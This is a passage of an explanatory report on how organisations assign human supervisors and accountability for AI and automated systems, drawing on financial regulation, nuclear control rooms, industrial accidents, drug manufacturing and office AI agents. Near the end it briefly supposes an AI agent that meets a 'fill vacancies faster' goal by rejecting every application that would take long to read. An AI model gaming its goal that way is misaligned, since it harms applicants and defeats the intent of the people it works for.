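Britain's senior managers regime makes individual executives answer for parts of a bank, insurer or investment firm. The law requires a name here, because a regulator must approve each senior manager and the firm must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area of responsibility and the regulator proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The executive in charge of lending would normally answer for an AI system that scores loan applications.

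A manager can be held personally responsible for supervising technology that somebody else supplies. In 2018 a computer migration at TSB Bank failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready for the migration.

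This gives executives a strong personal reason to organise checks well. It also prevents a firm from blaming the vendor for everything. But the senior manager may be several levels above the people who look at the output and never see a loan decision. The regime requires the manager to explain a failure, but leaves them to make sure that someone else is checking.

Germany's Road Traffic Act defines a driverless vehicle's technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. If the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle alone, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor assesses it and decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also switch off the driving function promptly when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop. In Baum and Laux's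 terms, the supervisor acts as a gate when approving manoeuvres and as a switch when deactivating the vehicle.

The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously, which is reasonable only because the vehicle must be able to recognise its own limits and stop safely without help. Few office AI systems can do this. An AI system that writes a plausible but false sentence in a contract gives no signal that it needs a supervisor. The German Act also addresses financial responsibility more directly than the AI Act does. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company operating it, must make sure somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks and must buy liability insurance that also covers the supervisor.

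British data-protection law does not require organisations to name a supervisor. Since February 2026, under changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

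This test concerns what happened in a particular decision, not who held the post. A company that had appointed a highly qualified reviewer would still fail it if the reviewer approved everything unread. This is hard to prove. Suppose a system recommends the right outcome in 95% of cases, and a careful manager catches 80% of its mistakes without overturning anything else. The manager should overturn about 4% of recommendations, and has only about a 0.03% chance of approving 200 in a row (0.96²⁰⁰), so such a run would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If the system is right 99.5% of the time, the chance rises to about 45% (0.996²⁰⁰), and the same run would be very little evidence of it.

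An organisation also has an incentive to describe a weak check as meaningful, because the extra safeguards then stop applying. The AI Act avoids this problem, since a high-risk system remains high-risk however much a human is involved. On the other hand, a British employer cannot meet the test just by producing a training certificate and an assignment letter. The German law comes closest of the four to guaranteeing a supervisor real control, because it defines the role by what the person can do to the machine.

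### When another company holds the records

Even a well-chosen supervisor may be unable to explain a decision afterwards. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), describe how the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the technical evidence because other companies in the supply chain hold parts of it. A company's own records often show what went into an AI service and what came out, but they may omit the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration and thresholds that produced the result.

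If a cracked board went out after a cloud company updated the inspection model, the supervisor could show the plant manager the board's score and release time. Without a record of the model version, neither could tell whether the old model would have flagged the board. Rerunning the photograph through the system a month later may not help, because the system may have changed again.

The AI Act only partly solves this, even for high-risk systems. Vendors must design these systems to log events automatically, but Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep only the logs "under their control", for at least six months in most cases. The vendor must keep the logs it controls. Yet for most high-risk uses, Article 86 allows a person significantly affected by a decision to demand that the deployer explain the system's role in it. An employer that denied someone a promotion might have to explain a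 ranking whose details are stored on another company's servers.

German law requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store specified data, including the vehicle's position, its software version, any commands sent to it from outside and when somebody approved a manoeuvre. The manufacturer must equip the vehicle so that the keeper can do this. A factory could ask for something similar in its contract, where the vendor would attach the model version and threshold to every fault score and give the factory a copy to keep.

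## How do hazardous plants define a shift supervisor's responsibility?

The AI Act lets a factory decide how to organise the people who oversee its AI systems, but an American nuclear plant has much less choice about who supervises its reactor. Unless the reactor is in cold shutdown or refuelling, someone with a senior operator's licence must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed operator must be at the controls. *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995), a warning to plants from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes seven lapses between 1992 and 1994. They lasted from a few seconds to about 22 minutes, and the NRC took action against plants and individual operators over some of them.

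Nuclear, chemical and oil plants have long had to make one person responsible for a process that many people and machines run. Their rules for this are more detailed than anything in AI law, and investigations of their accidents show how a supervisor's role can fail.

### The licensed senior operator

US federal regulations in the eCFR define a senior operator as someone licensed to operate a plant's controls and to direct other licensed operators. The licence is valid at only one plant, and the holder cannot transfer it. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, according to NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for inspectors. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under an active operator's instruction before returning to the job. Operators must also pass regular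 examinations.

Several of these arrangements followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in 1979. The NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980) listed new requirements for plants, covering shift handovers, the shift supervisor's responsibilities and, according to the NRC's *Task I.A.1*, the supervisor's administrative duties, which could distract from running the plant. In 1983 the NRC added minimum numbers of licensed operators for every shift.

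Another requirement created the role of shift technical advisor, who has expertise in reactor physics and thermodynamics and advises the crew when something abnormal happens. The advisor does not need an operator's licence. Many plants also have the advisor independently review other decisions, such as whether a safety system still counts as operable.

*Shift Superintendent's Authority, Responsibilities & Duties* (1985), a procedure from the San Onofre plant in California, put the new approach into practice. The superintendent must keep "a broad perspective" and should avoid getting absorbed in one operation while several are under way. Superintendents may have special assignments, usually for a year at a time, but must not work on them during a shift.

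The same procedure still allows the superintendent to approve time cards, sit on committees and help process union grievances. The problem seems to have persisted elsewhere. NEI's *EB 17-12*, a bulletin from the American nuclear industry's trade association, reports that administrative duties often keep supervisors from coaching and observing people in the field. The bulletin concerns first-line supervisors generally, so it does not show that control room commanders are doing paperwork, but it does suggest that such duties tend to gradually return.

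The San Onofre superintendent can stop or postpone any test, maintenance or engineering work that they think could endanger safe operation. Before restarting after an unplanned shutdown, the superintendent must work out the cause and decide that it is safe to continue, and should also try to get a senior manager's agreement. The superintendent can therefore stop work alone, even out of excessive caution, but will usually have to persuade someone else before restarting.

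### Passing command to a deputy

One person cannot stay in a control room for a whole shift without a break, so plants need a way to hand over command. At San Onofre, the superintendent has ultimate authority over the plant "until properly relieved". The superintendent normally delegates the "control room command function" to a control room supervisor, who must also have a senior licence. Whoever holds this function directs the operators, decides who may enter, and must stay inside the control room area. In an emergency, that person has the superintendent's full authority until the superintendent returns. The superintendent then normally takes command.

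A superintendent who delegates the function is still responsible for it and for the whole plant, while the deputy is responsible for what happens in the control room. Plants can also choose a successor in advance. *Inspection Report No. 50-333/94-13 Response*, from the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, provides for an assistant shift supervisor who takes command of the control room when the supervisor says so, and takes over all of the supervisor's authority if the supervisor is incapacitated.

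A handover can go wrong even when everyone involved is competent. On 3 June 1992, the senior shift supervisor at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey handed the control room to a second supervisor and went to a meeting. The second supervisor later left to check some equipment, believing that the shift technical advisor, who also had a senior licence, had taken over. The advisor thought the handover had not happened yet and went back to an office outside, leaving by a different exit. The operators at the controls noticed that both had gone and paged the advisor, who returned within three minutes.

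This was a misunderstanding rather than a lack of effort, since each would presumably have stayed if they had known the other was leaving. The advisor's double role may have contributed, because an advisor who could never take command would have been an unlikely person to leave in charge.

At the Byron plant in Illinois the following year, a foreman who did not usually work in the control room relieved the senior engineer there, then left to investigate an equipment problem. The control room had no senior operator for 22 minutes, and the operators did not notice until someone called and asked for the engineer.

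Some plants responded by putting clips or bands on supervisors' security cards to remind them not to walk out. A clip may help a supervisor who forgets that they are in command, but the supervisor at Hope Creek believed that somebody else was. A better remedy for that mistake is the "three-part communication" that nuclear plants use for important instructions, in which one person gives the message, the other repeats it back, and the first confirms that it is right. If the second supervisor had said "you have command" and waited for the advisor to repeat it, the advisor would have either accepted or objected. Incoming operators may also announce to the crew that they have formally taken over, so that others know who should be at the controls.

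### What a shift handover must contain

Command also has to pass between shifts. Nuclear plants typically designate in writing who is responsible for each function on a shift, including firefighting and emergency shutdown, and forbid people to leave until someone has taken over all their duties.

*Shift handover*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a more general method. The outgoing staff prepare, the two shifts exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they take responsibility. The exchange should be face to face, both spoken and written, and last as long as it needs to. HSE wants the two shifts to take joint responsibility for the exchange, which makes sense because only the incoming staff can tell whether they have understood.

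HSE says the organisation should work out what incoming staff need to know, rather than prescribing a list of contents for the written record. A discussion paper from ABS, which sets standards for ships and offshore structures, gives current work and available resources as examples, and recommends having the logs and work permits to hand.

Letting each person decide what to pass on at shift handover is dangerous. Before the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, one shift did not tell the next that workers had replaced a safety valve with a blank metal plate. The new shift then took the actions that started the disaster. The public inquiry found that the platform had no written handover procedure and that the lead production operator decided what to note down and pass on, according to the website Human Factors 101. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note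 no. 10* summarises later HSE research on 16 offshore companies, which found that some had still not clearly defined responsibilities or information needs at handover, and that some did little or nothing to monitor handovers.

A standard form can also leave out something vital. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, three pipelines delivered fuel to the storage tanks, but the handover form covered only one of them. It recorded the situation at the end of the shift, not what had happened during it. Supervisors tried to allow 15 unpaid minutes for the handover. On the night of 10 December 2005, they were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. *Buncefield*, the account of the causes by the British regulators (the Competent Authority), attributes this confusion partly to the handover procedures and partly to overlapping windows on the only monitoring screen.

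Early the next morning a tank overflowed, and the petrol vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, as it had 14 times in the previous three months. Supervisors had often freed it themselves without recording those failures in the defects log, so each shift dealt with a small fault and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. An automatic cut-off switch also failed. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

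### Who was in charge at Texas City?

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates lighter liquids from heavier ones. For about three hours they pumped flammable liquid in and let little or none out. The tower overflowed into a vent stack, and the liquid that spilled from the stack formed a vapour cloud that exploded. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people, according to *BP Transcript 1*, a record of a public meeting of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

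The confusion about who was running the start-up began before dawn. Working from a small control room near the equipment, the night shift's lead operator partly filled the tower, then left about an hour early. His colleague in the main control room had been running other units and could tell the day shift little beyond a line in the logbook: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." (ISOM was the unit and "raff" the liquid.) The experienced day supervisor, whom the CSB calls Supervisor A, arrived more than an hour late and didn't discuss the handover with anyone from the night shift.

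At a meeting that morning, managers told another day supervisor, Supervisor B, that the start-up could not go ahead because the storage tanks seemed to be full. Nobody passed this on to the operators, and Supervisor A told them to start. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) notes that no BP manager above the frontline supervisors has acknowledged authorising the start-up.

Supervisor A left at 10:47 am because of a family emergency, and BP did not send a replacement. The CSB found that it was then unclear who was responsible for supervising the unit. Supervisor B was busy with a neighbouring unit and knew little about this one. The day shift's lead operator had received that title for the maintenance work before the start-up, but nobody had clearly put him in charge of the start-up. At 1:11 pm, nine minutes before the explosion, Supervisor A spoke to the lead operator and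 suggested opening a bypass valve to relieve the pressure in the tower.

A nuclear plant whose crew unexpectedly falls below the minimum must start looking for a replacement immediately and find one within two hours. The refinery had gone two hours and 33 minutes without its experienced supervisor.

The evidence does not show that another person with the title of supervisor would have prevented the explosion. The tower had been filling with its outlet valve closed for almost an hour when Supervisor A left. Its level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet and wrongly showed the level falling, a backup alarm did not sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use. Operators had also filled the tower above the gauge's range in most of the previous start-ups. The CSB thinks that Supervisor B would probably not have helped by coming to the control room, because he lacked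 the technical knowledge. Naming him as the responsible supervisor would have made it clear whom to question after the explosion. An expert with no other duties might have noticed that liquid was entering the tower and not leaving, though even Supervisor A's last suggestion dealt with the pressure and not with the liquid level that was causing it.

### Elements of the role

The nuclear documents and the events at Texas City suggest six things that a shift supervisor's role needs:

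| Element | In nuclear plants | At Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| One holder at a time | The holder keeps command until somebody relieves them | No clear supervisor after 10:47 |
| Authority to stop | The superintendent can stop work that may endanger safe operation | Managers thought the start-up was off, but the crew never heard |
| Tested competence | A personal licence, regular examinations and recent practice | Unit supervisors needed only an awareness of start-up procedures, with no check that they had it |
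| Limited other duties | No special assignments during a shift | The lead operator was also managing contractors, finding a spare part and training two people |
| Recorded handover | Logs, and written assignment of each function | A vague log entry and no record of completed start-up steps |
| An independent adviser | A technical advisor available to the crew | Two experienced technicians were working on another unit, where they earned more |

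This does not show how much each element contributes. The NRC credits its programmes after Three Mile Island with a large improvement in human performance, but it introduced them alongside better control-room design, emergency procedures and training. Nobody has a comparable set of plants where only the supervisor's role changed.

Records also help only if people fill them in truthfully. Before the Texas City start-up, a supervisor told technicians there was no time to finish checking the alarms, then initialled the form to say the checks were complete. The refinery had not properly checked its staffing either, but a trainee was told to initial the step confirming that it was adequate, and did so without knowing whether anyone had considered it.

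ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, also says that a nuclear plant's licence holder should fill certain posts with its own staff, including operational supervisors and people who supervise contracts. By contrast, Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* points out that the company that was legally the operator of the Buncefield fuel depot had a board of directors but no employees. The depot's "supervisors" supervised the flow of fuel and not necessarily any people, so a job title can be a poor guide to who is in charge.

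### Adding an AI system to the control room

The NRC gives senior operator licences to individuals, so an AI system that advises a nuclear control room could not hold that role. Federal rules require a licensed operator's knowledge and consent before anyone uses equipment that may affect the reactor's power. An AI system that recommends using this equipment therefore fits the existing roles more easily than one that operates it.

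The nearest human equivalent to an AI advisor is the shift technical advisor, who contributes expertise without taking command. Under San Onofre's procedure, a superintendent who makes a decision in abnormal circumstances that no procedure covers should record any advice that affected it and why they followed or rejected that advice. The procedure warns that the advisor may not fully understand the situation. This recording rule would suit an AI advisor too, particularly because it requires a reason even when the superintendent agrees. If supervisors had to justify only their disagreements, accepting the AI's advice would be easier than rejecting it. Requiring written reasons for hundreds of routine recommendations would again overload the supervisor with paperwork, so it would be wise to keep San Onofre's restriction to abnormal cases.

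An AI adviser is independent only if it uses information or a method that the crew is not relying on. San Onofre forbids basing a decision on a single instrument when another measures the same thing. At Texas City, a system that read only the level gauge would have repeated the gauge's error. A system trained on earlier start-ups might have learned that an overfilled tower was normal.

Even a simple system that compared the flows in and out would have done much better. Liquid entered at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour, from 9:51 am until liquid began to flow out at 12:59 pm, for a total of about 110,000 gallons. The tower held 154,800 gallons when full, so this was enough to fill roughly 120 feet of it. A faulty meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. Even if the crew had believed that figure, they could have calculated that the liquid had risen by about 96 feet,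 which contradicted a gauge reading of less than nine. But the control system put the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

A company might also cut the crew because of AI. BP had merged two control-room positions into one in 1999, and later estimated that running three units in steady conditions took 10.5 hours of the operator's 12-hour shift, or 88% of it. The CSB cites a study in which operators' workload more than doubled when something went wrong. Suppose an AI system reduced the routine work by 40%. The operator would then be free for almost half of a routine shift, and a manager might add another unit. But if the work on the original three units doubled in an emergency, those three units alone would take up 105% of the operator's time.

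In its guidance on exemptions from the minimum staffing rule, the NRC says advanced automation will probably change the roles, composition and size of crews. It asks plants to justify any exemption with a staffing plan and supporting analysis. A conventional reactor would need such an exemption to run without a senior operator in its control room.

Part 53, a separate set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, links staffing to plant design. If a plant depends on people's actions to limit an accident, its owner must designate senior operators to supervise the others and use human-factors analysis to show that the crew is large and qualified enough. At "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose designs meet specified technical conditions, operators can work under a general licence instead of individual ones. NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for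 Commercial Nuclear Plants* also allows plants to have engineering expertise available instead of a dedicated shift technical advisor.

As with Germany's driverless vehicles, the case for lighter supervision under Part 53 depends on what the plant can safely do without people. A plant that still needs people in an emergency would not meet that standard, even if its AI system gave excellent advice.

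The older control-room rule does not address how far a senior operator may rely on AI advice, who must approve a model update, or whether a shift may continue if the system fails. HSE's page on handover is about communication between people and does not mention AI, but its principle of starting from what the incoming shift needs to know still applies. A supervisor taking over a control room with an AI adviser would need to know which version is running, which of its functions or sensors are out of service, and which of its recommendations the previous shift rejected or left undecided.

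## Who is assigned to check AI output in factories, offices and AI laboratories?

Few workplaces that use AI have one identifiable person in command, as a nuclear control room always does. In factories, a worker or quality department whose job existed before the AI system often checks its output. In offices, companies tend to name an executive as the owner of AI, while someone more junior handles its output. Some software projects hold whoever submits AI-written code responsible for it. There is much more information about whom organisations name than about how often those people reject an AI system's proposals.

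### Workers who can overrule the system

When AI inspects products, the worker on the line may have the final say on each item. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of this arrangement, in which workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products were defective. They all saw an AI system's assessment and could overrule it. Some also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that had most influenced the assessment.

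Workers with the heatmap were 7.7 percentage points more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Both groups had the same authority, so the difference came from what they could see. An inspector who sees only a high fault score for a circuit board has little basis for disputing it, but one who sees from a heatmap that the system is reacting to a shadow can dismiss the flag with some confidence. This was an experiment, and workers may behave differently during an ordinary shift with a production target to meet.

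*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports overrides observed during normal work at warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the instructions were hard to carry out, and using a larger box was easier.

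The researchers then changed the algorithm to predict when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and adjust its recommendation in advance. In a randomised experiment, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, down from 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The override records helped by showing where the algorithm's instructions didn't suit the work. But the 5.8% figure alone doesn't measure how good the packers' judgement was, because it includes both corrections and shortcuts.

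### Medicine factories

Medicine manufacturers have long had to decide who may approve each important step. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines safely and consistently, requires firms to qualify people for their tasks and monitor their work. An opinion article in PharmTech (2026) notes that GMP holds a named person accountable for each important decision, and that this person has the authority to make it. In the EU, for example, a Qualified Person, who must have specified training and experience, certifies each batch before its release.

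American rules give much of this authority to a department. Under section 211.22 of the federal drug regulations, a firm's quality control unit has the responsibility and authority to approve or reject materials, finished drugs, and the procedures and specifications that affect their quality. US regulators expect this unit to review AI output as well. A production manager therefore cannot put an AI-written procedure into use without the unit's approval. The rule doesn't specify who in the unit must read the procedure, so the firm still has to choose someone.

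The EU is also preparing Annex 22, a set of rules for AI in medicine manufacturing. The European Commission and an international association of medicines inspectorates consulted on a draft between July and October 2025, and received about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said in February 2026 that it expected a final document by the end of the year. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online.

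The draft concentrates on critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it accepts only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out generative AI. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing this exclusion because many respondents to the consultation supported the excluded technologies, and that it scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. In less critical work, the draft lets firms use generative AI if qualified people are responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose.

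When a model advises a human operator, the draft lets the firm test the model less thoroughly if the firm relies more on the operator. The firm must then include the operator's responsibility in its written description of what the model is for, and an expert in the process must approve that description before the model undergoes acceptance tests. The firm must also keep records and monitor the operator's performance "like any other manual process". Depending on how critical the work is and how well the firm has tested the model, the operator may have to review every output.

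This is unusually clear about what the human is supposed to contribute, but a person is an uncertain substitute for testing, as the experiment with the circuit-board robot suggested. It is also hard to monitor an operator when the model makes few errors. If 1% of outputs contain an error, an operator who reviews 300 outputs will have about three errors to catch. If the operator catches two, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 99%. To find out whether the operator is reviewing consistently, a firm would have to plant errors or wait for thousands of outputs.

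The draft also requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm has to measure how well people do the job before it introduces the model. It also suggests that a model could mark low-confidence cases as "undecided" and send them to a person. This saves the person time, but it gives the model a large part in choosing what the person sees, and errors the model makes confidently would not be marked "undecided".

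Bhandari describes an error that got past reviewers who saw every case. A pharmaceutical client used an AI tool to classify deviations (departures from normal manufacturing procedure) by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. During a periodic review, someone compared the sites and noticed that the tool had never rated a deviation above medium at one of them. That site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site. It looked for words such as "sterile" and, when it didn't find them, rated deviations low or medium, including some that should have been rated high. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

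The quality team had the authority to reject a classification but no obvious reason to do so. Suppose 20% of deviations at similar sites are high-risk. A single "medium" rating would not be suspicious, but 20 consecutive ratings with no "high" would occur by chance only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). Someone therefore has to examine the results together, in addition to the people who approve them one at a time. In the circuit-board factory, the process engineer could do this each week by comparing fault rates between product types.

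### Driverless machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) defines the supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck that carries pallets around a factory, as the person responsible for watching the machine remotely. The regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, so its requirements do not yet show what most factories do.

If such a machine needs a supervisory function, its manufacturer must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether it is in a safe position. The machine must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention. The supervisor can use the function only to stop or start the machine, or to bring it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

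These powers are deliberately narrow, because a remote supervisor who could steer the truck at will might introduce new dangers. They match the information that the supervisor receives. However, the rule is mainly about what the manufacturer builds. A screen can be active without anyone watching it, and the regulation sets no limit on how many trucks one person may supervise. The AI Act's duty to assign an overseer will not apply directly either, so the factory has to decide how many trucks each person supervises through its own safety assessment.

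### Who owns AI in an office?

Surveys of office practice often ask which executive is in charge of AI. In *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, Hinton (2026) reports the answers of 514 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who run a company's IT security. The owner varies with the size of the company:

| Company's annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Most common owner of AI governance | Companies where the CISO owns it |
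|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | The CISO (26%) | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | The chief information officer (38%) | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | A chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 7% |

Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. Among the largest companies, the chief information officer came second with 18%. In a group of 73, the difference between 22% and 18% is about three people, so another sample could easily produce a different order. Other executives at the same companies might also have given different answers.

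The survey came from IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. Both would benefit if companies created more senior security posts. They found that 65% of the largest companies had a head of AI security, but only 18% had made it a dedicated job, while 47% had added it to an existing leadership role. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of smaller ones had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

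Other surveys cover who is held accountable when something goes wrong. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports a survey by 8x8, a vendor of business communications software. In it, 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for AI agents' errors, even when somebody else controlled the agents. *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives by IBM, which sells AI systems and tools for governing them. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control.

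In a survey by Asana, which sells software for organising work, 20% of workers said they would hold the user of a failed AI agent accountable, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator. Startups Magazine reports that another 39% said nobody was responsible or that they did not know whom to blame. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes managers in a Wharton study as similarly unclear about who should be responsible.

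The companies behind the 8x8, IBM and Asana surveys all have products to sell, and a finding that customers lack control or clarity could help sell them. The results are also hard to compare, because people who name different roles may be answering different questions. A company might reasonably make one executive responsible for its AI policy, a manager responsible for an agent and the user responsible for reading each answer. To measure disagreement properly, a survey would need to ask several colleagues who was responsible for the same error in the same system.

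### The employee who deals with the output

An executive responsible for AI governance will rarely see an individual loan refusal or draft letter. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had used workplace AI systems for at least three months, and asked who made each decision and who had to explain it. The workers also demonstrated how they used the systems.

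The six doctors in the study used AI that suggested diagnoses or marked possible abnormalities on scans. They made the final decision and answered for it. One radiologist described the human as "still the gold standard". The five bank employees worked with an automated system that approved or refused loans. They had to explain the result to customers even though they had not made the decision.

The remaining five worked in management, scheduling, recruitment and similar jobs, where an AI system allocated shifts or other work, or made recommendations that people were expected to follow. A manager could be formally allowed to override a recommendation but still treat it as the default. Lee and colleagues chose these workplaces because they contrasted, and recruited participants through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. Their interviews show that all three arrangements exist, but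 not how common each one is.

With some office tools, the only person checking the answer is the one who asked the question. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez et al., 2026) describes a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that introduced an AI search tool for questions about human resources. The tool answered from internal documents and linked to its sources. Of 25 employees surveyed, 13 said they rarely or never clicked on those sources.

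Some of them may have asked about things they could verify in other ways. In interviews, employees described comparing the new tool with the old one, or asking colleagues and the human resources department when in doubt. Nineteen of the 25 said they would rephrase the question if the answer was poor. But people can only do this if they notice that the answer is poor, and a wrong figure for parental leave may look right. The survey is too small to estimate how often people check answers across the company, but it does show that giving people a way to check, even with a single click, does not mean that most of them will use it.

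### Recording disagreement

A company can list its named owners without knowing whether any of them has ever rejected an AI recommendation. In People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, Kaan Esendemir, an architect of corporate AI systems, explains that companies usually record the final outcome but do not always record separately that someone disagreed with the AI. For example, if a recruiter interviews an applicant whom the screening tool ranked low, the company's records may show the interview but not why the recruiter ignored the ranking.

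The article suggests choosing three important workflows, counting the overrides recorded over six months and finding out what happened in each case. This takes little effort. A count of zero should be investigated, because it could mean that nobody is checking, that the company did not record the overrides, or that the system had few cases.

Even an accurate count of how often people follow a system's recommendations is hard to interpret. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of repeated violence in domestic abuse cases, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, cited this figure in a paper on human oversight. It accepted that officers might have good reason to trust the tool, but questioned how much independent judgement remained.

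The agreement rate cannot settle this. Suppose a simpler system answers only yes or no and is right 95% of the time. One officer rejects all the wrong recommendations and no others, so every final decision is right. Another rejects 5% of recommendations at random, and so also agrees with the system 95% of the time, but only 90.5% of that officer's final decisions are right (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), which is worse than following the system every time. To tell these officers apart, someone has to find out later whether the rejected recommendations were wrong.

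Managers can also make a formal power to override almost unusable. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined what help they could get. On paper, every jobseeker had an adviser who could change the category. According to the EDPS, as described by People Managing People, advisers had too many cases, too little training and no guidance on when a change was justified. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they attracted attention from higher up.

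### Agents with a human owner

An AI agent can take many actions in a day without a person checking each one, so some companies assign a person to the agent itself. Entra, Microsoft's software for managing who has access to a company's systems, distinguishes between an agent's owner, who manages its technical setup, and its sponsor, who answers for its business purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. This division is useful, but neither role requires anyone to read what the agent produces.

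Some companies also plan to hire managers for this work. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* cites Microsoft's 2025 survey of 31,000 employees in 31 countries. In that survey, 46% of leaders said their companies were using agents to automate whole processes, and 28% of managers planned to hire someone specifically to manage teams of people and AI. The 28% figure covers hiring plans only, and Microsoft sells the agents these new managers would oversee.

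Naming a supervisor is more useful if the company also writes down what the agent may do. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of the agent's purpose, its access to other systems, the evidence it needs before acting and when it must stop and pass a case to a person. The record also sets out when somebody must approve the arrangement again, such as after a model update or an incident. Holmström offers no data on whether companies with such records make fewer errors.

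The proposal has three levels of autonomy, which he illustrates with customers' questions about bills. They apply just as well to a factory in which an AI system recommends the temperature of a soldering oven:

| Level | What the system could do in the factory | What the technician would do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommend a new temperature | Decide and enter the setting |
| Conditional automation | Change the temperature by up to 3°C if two sensors agree | Decide on larger changes and conflicting readings |
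| Delegated execution | Make all routine changes within a wider range | Monitor the results and withdraw permission if necessary |

A change in software permissions can be enough to move the system down this table. Holmström argues that each move needs a new decision and new evidence, because a system that is good at one step may be bad at the next. Otherwise the technician might still be listed as the one who "approves settings" after the system has started changing them itself. He also warns that as work passes between people, each assumes someone earlier has checked it, until verification is "everyone’s responsibility and no one’s explicit task". This happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*.

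The owner's instructions also matter. People Managing People describes online experiments led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to do the reporting, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 12% did so in one study and 16% in another.

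The most anyone could earn was 60 cents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a company, but its direction is still a concern for anyone who sponsors an agent. A manager who tells an agent to fill vacancies faster sets a goal but not a method. If the agent then rejects every application that would take long to read, the manager should have to explain why the instruction did not prevent this. A record of the agent's permissions would make that easier to explain.

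### The person who submits the code

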